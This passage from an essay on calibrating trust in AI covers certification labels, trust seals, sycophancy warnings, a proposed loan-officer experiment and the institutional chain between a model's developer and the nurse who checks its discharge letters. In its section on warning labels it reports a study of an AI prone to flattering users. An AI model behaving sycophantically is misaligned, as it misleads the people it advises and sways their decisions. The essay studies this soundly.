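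The researchers had expected people in the extra condition, who heard nothing about the experts, to give the same ratings as people who heard that experts didn't understand. But their ratings were closer to those of people who heard that experts did understand, and only the drop to 2.60 was statistically significant. The earlier results may therefore mean that people start with some unearned sense of understanding and lose part of it when they learn that even experts don't understand. Fullerton and colleagues say their data can't rule out that experts' understanding raises ratings too.

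These experiments give some reason to worry about Cleo, the loan officer who hears which cue the network uses, although no participant rated a neural network or had to act on a rating. She might overestimate how much that one true sentence has taught her, and overrule scores in cases the sentence doesn't cover. If Fullerton and colleagues' results apply to networks, auditors could reduce this risk by saying plainly which parts of the network nobody understands.

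### Trusting a label

Users usually learn much less from a certificate than Cleo is told. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested an existing certificate, the Digital Trust Label, which the nonprofit Swiss Digital Initiative developed. An auditor checks a product against 35 criteria in four groups: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The label is valid for three years, with two audits in that time.

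The researchers surveyed 302 Swiss adults, chosen to match the population in age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI from medical diagnosis, hiring and loan approval, and one low-stakes use from music recommendations, route planning and price comparison. They rated how much they would trust each AI and how willing they would be to use it, on scales from 0 to 100. Then they read about the label and rated the same AI again, this time as if it had been awarded the label.

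| Rating (0 to 100) | Without the label | With the label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

These changes were small to medium by the usual conventions. The label raised trust in both low-stakes and high-stakes uses, so the gap between them shrank only from about 17 points to 15. Some of the increase may also come from the study's design, because people answered the same question again just after reading about the label and could easily guess which way the researchers expected them to move. No comparison group answered twice without seeing the label.

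*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from a preregistered online study. Seals generally did not affect how much participants trusted an AI system, but trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This makes sense if a seal transfers trust from the issuer to the product, because someone who doesn't trust the issuer has no trust to transfer.

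Other studies have also found no effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) lists two, from 2008 and 2024, alongside a 2020 proposal that labels increase trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness, the "trust tipping point". The larger gains for high-stakes uses in the Swiss survey are compatible with a similar pattern, since trust in those uses started lower. But if labels do most for the least trustworthy systems, they will raise trust most where users should be most careful, unless auditors withhold labels from those systems.

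Labels can also make people suspicious. *Why So Skeptical?*, an experiment on website seals with 757 people, found that people sceptical of a seal mistrusted the provider more and felt less protected. An AI company that puts a little-known auditor's mark on its product might therefore lose some of the customers it hoped to reassure.

These results don't show whether the labels improved anyone's judgement. The AI systems in the Swiss survey were imaginary, so no label was false and no system gave a wrong answer. Researchers therefore can't check whether a participant who rated the loan system nine points higher was right to do so. To measure calibration, they have to attach some labels to systems that don't deserve them and see whether people can tell which ones, or at least whether people's reliance matches how well the systems perform.

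### Trust that does not change reliance

People can also report a change in trust without changing their behavior much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI prone to flattery. Participants saw either no label, a notice that it was an AI, a warning about sycophancy, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

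The plain notice made no detectable difference. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the AI's morals, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and in its performance, by 0.11. These effects are small. Even with the largest, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would trust the AI's morals less than a randomly chosen person who saw no label about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the warning had no effect. The warnings had only a limited effect on how much the AI's advice swayed people.

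A sycophancy warning is crude process information because it describes a tendency that affects many of the AI's answers without identifying which ones it has distorted. If the AI tells a woman she was right to quarrel with her brother, she can't work out from the warning whether it would have agreed with him if he had asked instead. It's not surprising that she says she trusts the AI less but takes its advice anyway.

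According to a summary on the website of OwnYourAI, a vendor, one experiment found that trust fell more sharply after a certified system proved unreliable than after an uncertified one did, because the certificate had raised people's expectations. A vendor's summary is weak evidence, but the finding fits Lee and See's warning that trust based on a category can collapse when events contradict it. However, it only shows that people learn from failures they can see, and the loan officers would rarely see them, since nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

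### What the public wants from auditors

Participants in the Swiss survey liked the idea of labelled AI, but the label raised their trust only modestly. Of the participants, 81 per cent said they would rather use an AI with a label, and 6 per cent preferred one without. Asked whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, 71 per cent said yes and 14 per cent said no. But only 55 per cent agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, and trust in the high-stakes systems rose by nine points. The survey was representative of the Swiss population in age and gender, but it was small and asked about one label that participants had just read about, so it is a poor guide to whether people elsewhere would believe an outside evaluator's report on a chatbot in 2026.

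Before the survey, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people at length. The interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they certify, and they wanted to know who set the criteria and who checked them. Some said that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Their concern is reasonable, because the label's reliability criteria include keeping the service running, which a loan network could do perfectly while rejecting every creditworthy applicant.

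*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about labels in AI development. Interviewees were divided over whether companies should certify themselves or have third parties do it, but the credibility of the label's issuer and the label's ease of use influenced trust most.

### Confidence that someone has checked

On this evidence, most people who trust a certified AI system seem to have a general confidence that someone has checked it. The Swiss participants trusted a loan system more after reading about a label that contains no information about how the system judges applicants. In the interviews, only 2 of the 12 people thought the criterion "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. Participants in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues had the least understanding of seals that verify an AI system, but wanted those seals the most. It is reasonable to want experts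 to check what one can't check oneself, but people who want this aren't relying on knowledge of how the system works.

Users shown these labels are in much the same position as Ada, the loan officer who hears only that experts approve. Their trust is institution-based, and it can be well founded if the institution is good. The labels gave them no information about process, so it would be unfair to conclude that users are incapable of secondhand process-based trust. The sycophancy warning came closer to providing such information, but it didn't tell people which answers to doubt.

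### An experiment to tell them apart

A better experiment would give people different messages about the same network and then see which of its outputs they accept. Participants could play loan officers and earn money for each correct decision, without learning whether they were right until the end. Each applicant would be either a good or a bad risk, so an officer who overrules a wrong score always makes the right decision. Let q be the share of the network's scores that are right, a the share of right scores the officer accepts, and b the share of wrong scores she accepts. Then:

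correct decisions = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

Suppose a good network is right 90 per cent of the time and a poor one 40 per cent. Invented acceptance rates show why the researchers would have to test both:

| Message to the officers | Right scores accepted | Wrong scores accepted | Correct decisions with the good network | Correct decisions with the poor network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 58% | 48% |
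| A seal | 80% | 80% | 74% | 44% |
| A warning about which cue the network uses | 80% | 30% | 79% | 74% |

In an experiment that put the seal only on good networks, the seal would improve decisions by 16 points. On a poor network, the same seal makes decisions worse because the officers accept more of the network's scores, both right and wrong. The warning improves decisions with both kinds of network because the officers then accept right scores far more often than wrong ones. The difference between these two acceptance rates, a − b, is therefore a better measure of calibration within a single network than any rating of trust.

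A seal could still help officers choose between networks if it carries some information. Suppose half the networks in the experiment are good. For one group of officers, the seal goes to 90 per cent of the good networks and 10 per cent of the poor ones, so a network with a seal is good nine times out of ten. For another group, the seal goes to half of each kind, so it gives no information about quality. The researchers would tell each group its rates. If both groups relied equally on sealed networks, they would be responding to the seal itself and ignoring how well the audit works.

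To find out whether anyone's trust is process-based, the researchers would then repeat the retraining that showed how Ada, Ben and Cleo differed, after which the network favours mill workers. One group would see a renewed seal, another the unchanged error rate, and a third a description of the new cue. Only officers with secondhand process-based trust should start to overrule the baker's score while still accepting the scores of long-serving mill workers. Since officers have their own opinions about applicants, the researchers should compare officers who see the same applicant and score after different messages.

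Another group should get a false description of the cue. If these officers confidently overrule the wrong scores, their trust is process-based but badly calibrated, because their expert was mistaken. Other officers should be told only which applicants to accept, not why. They might do as well as those who know the cue on applicants the instructions cover. To tell these two groups apart, the researchers could ask both to predict the score of a woman who has run her own café for twenty years. Officers who know that the network favours mill workers can guess that it will mark her down, but officers following instructions about steady employees have to decide whether she counts as one.

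Before predicting any scores, the loan officers would rate their own understanding of the network, as participants did in Sloman and Rabb's experiments. Officers who hear that experts understand the network might rate themselves higher than those who hear nothing, yet predict no better. That would be a false sense of understanding, and researchers could measure its cost in bad loans. Another group could hear that the cue is a trade secret, to test whether secrecy removes the effect.

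The experiment would need to be large if the messages have effects as small as those of the sycophancy warnings. Researchers need about 16/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them. That is about 700 people per group for a difference of 0.15, the smallest the sycophancy researchers had decided in advance was worth caring about, and 64 per group for a difference of 0.5. If telling loan officers which cue the network uses helps them as much as the dairy operator's rule helped her, 64 per group should be enough.

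## From one operator to a chain of institutions

The proposed experiment on loan officers would give each officer one message from one expert. In practice, a finding about a network may pass through several organisations before it reaches the person who acts on it, and people at each one can shorten it, delay it or leave it out. The dairy operator needed no such chain, because she learned the pump's rule from a manual and training, watched the display, and switched off the automatic mode herself. People relied on long chains of strangers well before neural networks existed, and sociologists have studied how they do it.

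### Trusting people one has never met

In *Production of Trust* (1986), the sociologist Lynne Zucker distinguished three sources of trust in economic life. A saver may trust a banker because he has always paid her back, because he comes from the same town or church, or because the law makes him keep reserves and a certified accountant checks his books. The law and the accountant give her institution-based trust. Zucker called trust built on past dealings "process-based", although Lee and See would call it performance-based. In *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (2017), Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, including Zucker, propose that different degrees of uncertainty call for different sources of trust.

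Zucker's history covers the United States between 1840 and 1920, when immigration, internal migration, long-distance trade and the rapid failure of firms made it harder to deal only with people one knew. *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) examines cases where neither acquaintance nor a contract can protect someone. A patient in an emergency room can't choose her surgeon, tell him how to operate or judge whether he did it well. She relies on what Shapiro calls the guardians of trust, such as licensing boards, inspectors, auditors and insurers.

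Shapiro then asks who guards the guardians. Inspectors also know more than the people they protect, work out of their sight, and can lie or take bribes. So societies appoint people to watch the inspectors, but these watchers pose the same problem. She answers that in the end people simply trust someone. Möllering (2005) similarly argues in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* that an institution can be a source of trust only for people who trust the institution. This fits the experiment in which seals raised trust in an AI system only among people who trusted the issuer.

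Guardians can also make fraud easier. Shapiro reports that some swindlers sought inspections, hoping for an incompetent inspector, because a pass helped them sell. She also describes issuers of risky securities who bought a guarantee from a reputable insurer. Overworked analysts gave the securities a good rating because they looked at the insurer instead of the project, and investors lost their money.

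Giddens (1990), in *The Consequences of Modernity*, describes how ordinary people live with this dependence on experts. He uses "expert systems" to mean bodies of technical and professional knowledge, not the computer programs of that name. Someone who climbs the stairs at home relies on architects' and builders' knowledge without sharing it. People meet these systems at "access points", where a doctor, clerk or flight attendant represents them, and an air crew's calm manner may reassure passengers as much as accident statistics do. For the baker, the access point is the loan officer. If Cleo seems confident in the score, the baker may come to trust a network that Cleo knows only from a message.

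### What the 2004 model left room for

Lee and See's model of an operator's trust includes reputation, gossip, and the organisation and culture around her. It covers trust in institutions as well as in machines. Trust in an institution can differ from trust in a person who works there. In research Lee and See cite, employees' trust in a supervisor depended on his ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on whether they felt it supported them and treated them fairly.

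But in the model, organisations mainly influence an operator who still gets information about the automation from its display and decides for herself. *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2021), co-written by the John D. Lee of the 2004 model, revised this picture. Chiou and Lee argued that research had concentrated too much on calibrating one person's trust and had neglected how people and increasingly capable automation adjust to each other. They wanted designers to support trusting as a continuing process, in which the automation responds to people's goals, and to consider how well the whole system copes with surprises. This approach suits a network that changes after a user has formed her opinion of it, but it is less help in working out how a nurse or loan officer should find out about the change.

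*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) separates intrinsic from extrinsic trust. A person's trust is intrinsic if she can follow the system's reasoning and it agrees with her own idea of good reasoning. Her trust is extrinsic if it comes from evaluation, such as test results or an expert's approval. Ada and Ben clearly have extrinsic trust. Cleo is harder to place, because she compares the network's reasoning with what she knows about lending, but has only an expert's word that the network reasons that way. Jacovi and colleagues also hold that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so a change in the system should change the trust. Retraining the loan network was a similar test.

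Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, start from people who never chose to use AI. The baker didn't pick the network that scored her and may not know it exists. Knowles and Richards argue that since nobody could assess every such system she encounters, the public can only trust or distrust AI as an institution, meaning the rules and their enforcement, not the companies. People need to know that someone with the right skills can examine these systems and has the authority to act on the findings. It also helps if the public can see regulators withdrawing harmful systems.

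Knowles and Richards also propose that explaining to the public how an AI works would reduce trust, because it implies that people have to check for themselves. This may be right about the baker, who mainly needs a fair decision and a way to challenge a bad one. It is wrong about Cleo, who has to accept or overrule a score this afternoon and can't learn which to do from the fact that regulation works. Knowles and Richards do insist that somebody must understand the network, and they would keep an AI out of decision-making altogether if nobody could explain to the relevant experts how it reaches its decisions.

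Work from 2026 has moved further from the single operator. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) describes people as trusting combinations of institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms. It adds that someone who has suffered surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust a system even if it meets every formal requirement. According to *Conditional Values* (2026), trust in an AI's competence, trust in technology companies, trust in regulators and trust in scientific experts are not interchangeable. If so, a single survey question about "trust in AI" can't show which part of the chain a person doubts, and a model of trust has to treat the parts separately.

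### The model rebuilt link by link

The chain from a neural network to its user passes through interpretability researchers, auditors, a regulator and the organisation that deploys the network. People at different links know different things, pass on different things, and can be over- or underconfident in different ways.

Most users see only the network's outputs, though some systems also attach a confidence to each answer. This confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80 of every 100 answers marked 80 per cent certain are right. But those 80 right answers could include all 50 on one topic and only 30 of the 50 on a harder one. A user who relies on the 80 per cent figure for the harder topic would then trust the network too much.

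An interpretability researcher may know some of the quantities the network computes and how some of them combine, usually for a narrow range of inputs. She should pass on her explanation along with that range and how often its predictions came true. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another, they often didn't get the answer they predicted, and a researcher who relies on that method should say so.

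An auditor knows what she tested, on which version and with how much access. She needs to report her verdict with the rate at which her methods find known faults. If she drops that figure to shorten the report, nobody later in the chain can work it out.

Regulators seldom examine the network themselves. They know which companies have filed evidence, which incidents people have reported and which auditors have turned out to be wrong, and they use this to grant permissions, set conditions and impose penalties. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) compares this to confidence in a pilot, which depends partly on the system that trains pilots and investigates incidents. It recommends setting controls according to the possible harm, the uncertainty, how easily someone can undo the action, and how likely the institution is to notice a failure. It also warns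 that these controls can't make up for a badly underestimated risk. A regulator therefore has to calibrate its trust in auditors as well as in networks, and unannounced repeat measurements, like those in Gujarat, are a good way to check the auditors.

The deploying organisation, such as a hospital or credit union, knows its own cases, staff and settings, which nobody earlier in the chain does. It tells staff what the system is for and what they should check. It is well calibrated if it permits only the uses that the evidence covers and that its own cases support. A hospital would fail this standard if it bought a program because the model inside had passed an audit, even though nobody had tested the program on hospital notes. The analysts who rated the insurer instead of the project made the same mistake. Knowles and Richards likewise point out that a sound component doesn't guarantee a sound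 system.

The user knows the case in front of her, and she is calibrated if she accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. She can also send information back up the chain by reporting mistakes. In the interviews that *Bridging the Communication Gap* reports, one person who works with AI doubted that he could rely on a label and said he would rather test models himself. Most users can't do that on any scale, so the operator's old tasks have to go to other people:

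| What the dairy operator did | Who does it for a neural network | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the machine's rule | Interpretability researchers, for parts of the network | Their explanation is wrong or covers too little |
| Predicted when the rule would stop working | Auditors, who search for failures | Nobody tries the kind of case that fails |
| Checked on the display that the machine followed its rule | The developer's monitoring, and tests by the deploying organisation | The user has no display of her own |
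| Decided when to use the automatic mode | The deploying organisation sets the permitted uses, and the user decides within them | The permission is too general for the case |
| Knew when the machine had changed | The developer, which makes the changes | Nobody passes the news on |
| Took over by hand | The user | She has lost the skill or has no time |
| Answered for spoiled milk | The developer, the supplier, the deploying organisation and the user, in shares that courts or regulators may have to settle | Each points to another |

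### An overnight update

Suppose a hospital uses a program that reads a patient's notes and drafts the letter that goes to her family doctor when she leaves. A software supplier built it on another company's general-purpose model. On Monday night the model's developer replaces it with a version that did better in its tests. On Tuesday morning the program has the same name and screen and writes letters in the same style.

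The old version sometimes got children's doses wrong, so the nurses who sign the letters learned to check the doses. The new version gets them right but leaves out three in ten of the allergies recorded only in the nursing notes, and the nurses are still checking doses.

The developer knows that the model has changed and can compare the two versions, but it doesn't have the hospital's notes, and the model's average score went up. An interpretability researcher could look for differences inside the two versions, but she would have little reason to check how they handle allergies. The auditor examined the old version, so her finding no longer applies, though the certificate may still be on the supplier's website. If the program counts as a medical device, a regulator may have approved a plan for updates. Otherwise, the regulator may hear nothing until a patient is harmed. The nurse could find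 the omission by reading all the notes again, but the program was supposed to save her that work. The family doctor is better placed than most to notice the omission, because her own records may list the allergy, but a doctor with a new patient has nothing to compare the letter with.

Some of these people have a legal duty to share what they know. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on them. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, organisations that deploy such systems will also have to monitor them and, if they have reason to suspect a risk, suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. The letter-drafting program might not count as high-risk. Even if it does, these duties mostly concern what organisations tell each other, and the hospital largely decides whether to tell a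 nurse on the ward about Monday night.

News of the change has to pass from the developer to the supplier, to the hospital's IT department, to the ward manager and then to the nurse. If each of these four handovers works 90 per cent of the time, the chance that she hears is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

If every handover worked 95 per cent of the time, the chance would rise to 81 per cent. The hospital could do slightly better by leaving the handovers alone and running a check of its own that discovers half of the changes nobody reported:

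0.66 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 83%

Such a check can be simple. The hospital could keep 200 sets of old notes, run them through the program every morning, and compare the letters with ones that staff have already corrected. If 20 of the 200 contain an allergy that only a nurse wrote down, the chance that the new version gets all 20 right is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. If only 2 do, the chance is 0.7², or 49 per cent, and the test could easily miss the fault. An IT department that picked notes at random might get only 2. A nurse is the person most likely to point out that allergies often appear only in the nursing notes.

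Even if nobody has told her anything, on Tuesday morning she can still check the items where a mistake would do the most harm, whether or not the program used to get them right. She can also write the letter herself when a patient has a dangerous allergy, and report any omission she finds. She could do more if the hospital had asked the supplier to show the version and its date on the screen, or to keep the old version running until the morning's tests were finished. Developers often let business customers stay on a specific dated version for a limited time.

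### When checking becomes a ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that the growth of auditing had produced much more comfort than knowledge. Auditors had shifted from examining an organisation's work to examining its internal controls. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. When a scandal showed that an audit had missed something, people usually asked for more auditing.

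The hospital's auditor could easily confirm that the supplier sent a notice, the IT department filed it and the ward manager ticked a box, while the letters still left out allergies. Checking the notices helps, but somebody also has to check the letters. Good paperwork can't improve the results when engineering colleges measure the smoke again, as they did in Gujarat, or when researchers plant a fault in an auditing game to see who finds it.

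Power's objection still partly holds, because tests can become rituals too. If the hospital uses the same 200 sets of notes for years and the supplier learns what they contain, the supplier may tune the program to them without improving its other letters. The hospital would have to replace some of the sets regularly and keep them all confidential. It would also have to give someone time to read the results, which is probably the step a busy hospital would drop.

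### Trustworthiness instead of trust

In *A Question of Trust* (2002), her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't, and that societies shouldn't simply try to increase trust. She also thought that many new forms of accountability distracted professionals from their real work, and that publishing more information doesn't help people who can't assess it.

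O'Neill's criticism applies well to the labels that raised trust in imaginary AI systems by several points without giving anyone a better way to judge those systems. A developer who stops a model from omitting allergies does more for patients than one who designs a more convincing certificate. Calibrated trust is close to what O'Neill wanted, since it rises only when the system deserves it.

But a trustworthy network doesn't remove the user's problem. A program that writes 97 good letters out of 100 deserves a lot of trust, but the nurse still has to work out which three to correct. Her checking may also help keep the program good. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users and AI companies as players in a repeated game, in which both sides gradually adopt the strategies that work best for them. When users trust fully and stop checking, companies can shift more and more risk onto them. Making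 checks easier gives companies a reason to be trustworthy. This result describes a mathematical model rather than real companies, but the mechanism is plausible, because a company that nobody checks loses less by cutting corners.

Shapiro adds that control has its own drawbacks. The hospital could order nurses to reread every page of notes before signing a letter, which would catch most of the missing allergies but leave little reason to have the program. She compares the dilemma to choosing between two kinds of statistical error. Strict rules prevent useful work and loose ones let abuse through, so people tend to want rules that are both strict and loose.

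### What a certificate can't know

The dairy operator knew that the vat held 50 litres, but no auditor or regulator has comparable knowledge of the patient whose letter is on the nurse's screen, because their findings have to cover thousands of patients. Much of the value of process knowledge was that it let the operator adjust her trust to each case, and a general certificate does not allow this.

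Some of it can be recovered if people in the chain pass on conditions as well as verdicts. "Approved for discharge letters" doesn't help the nurse decide which letters to check. If the auditor instead writes that she tested the program on doctors' notes but not on nursing notes, the nurse, who alone knows that this patient's allergy is in the nursing notes, can tell that this letter needs checking. Neither of them needs to know how the network works. The nurse would know where the evidence ends, which is enough for this letter, but unlike Cleo she would not know what the network does beyond that point.

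Conditions only help if the auditor thinks to state them, and she may not realise that nurses and doctors record different things. Someone at the hospital is most likely to notice. This is a reason to have the deploying organisation examine the network too, rather than only forward other people's certificates to its staff.

### Who answers for a missing allergy

If a patient has a serious reaction, the developer can say that its new model was better on average, the supplier can say that it forwarded the notice, the hospital can say that the product had a certificate, and the nurse can say that nobody told her. All of them may be telling the truth. Shapiro observes that overlapping safeguards sometimes catch one another's failures, but that when institutions depend on each other, one failure can also cause a series of others. Here the supplier, the hospital and the nurse all depended on the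 developer's tests.

Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators of a simulated dairy could hand control of the pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person, though it was really the same controller. Their decisions to hand over control depended on different factors in the two cases. The researchers suggested that people may feel they keep final responsibility when their partner is a machine but share it when their partner is a person. A network that comes with a certificate is a machine backed by many people. A nurse might therefore feel that she shares responsibility for the letter with experts she has never met, even though the hospital's policy holds her solely responsible once she signs it.

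Institutions can reduce this confusion by deciding beforehand who is responsible for finding which problems. It seems fair to give each task to whoever can do it most easily. The developer should announce every change, because nobody else can know of it for certain. The supplier should pass the announcement on and explain what it means for the product, and the hospital should run its old notes through the new version. A nurse should answer for the checks the hospital has asked her to make and given her time to make. Under this division, most of the blame for the missing allergy would fall on the hospital if it had never tested the update, even though the nurse was the last person to see the letter.

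### What is left to the operator

In this arrangement the nurse no longer needs to know the machine's rule, and could not learn it. She keeps the knowledge of the particular patient, the ability to do the task without the program, and the right to refuse its output. Hospitals can unintentionally take away the last two. Nurses who have not written a discharge letter for three years will write slowly and leave things out, as Bainbridge would have predicted. A ward that allows nurses four minutes per letter in effect prevents them from rejecting the program's letter and starting again from the notes.

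*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that people may follow a system's outputs only because their organisation's procedures leave them little choice. A hospital that counted how many of a program's drafts its nurses signed unchanged would learn very little about whether they trusted the program. It could learn more by counting how many wrong drafts they corrected, and whether that number fell in the week after an update.
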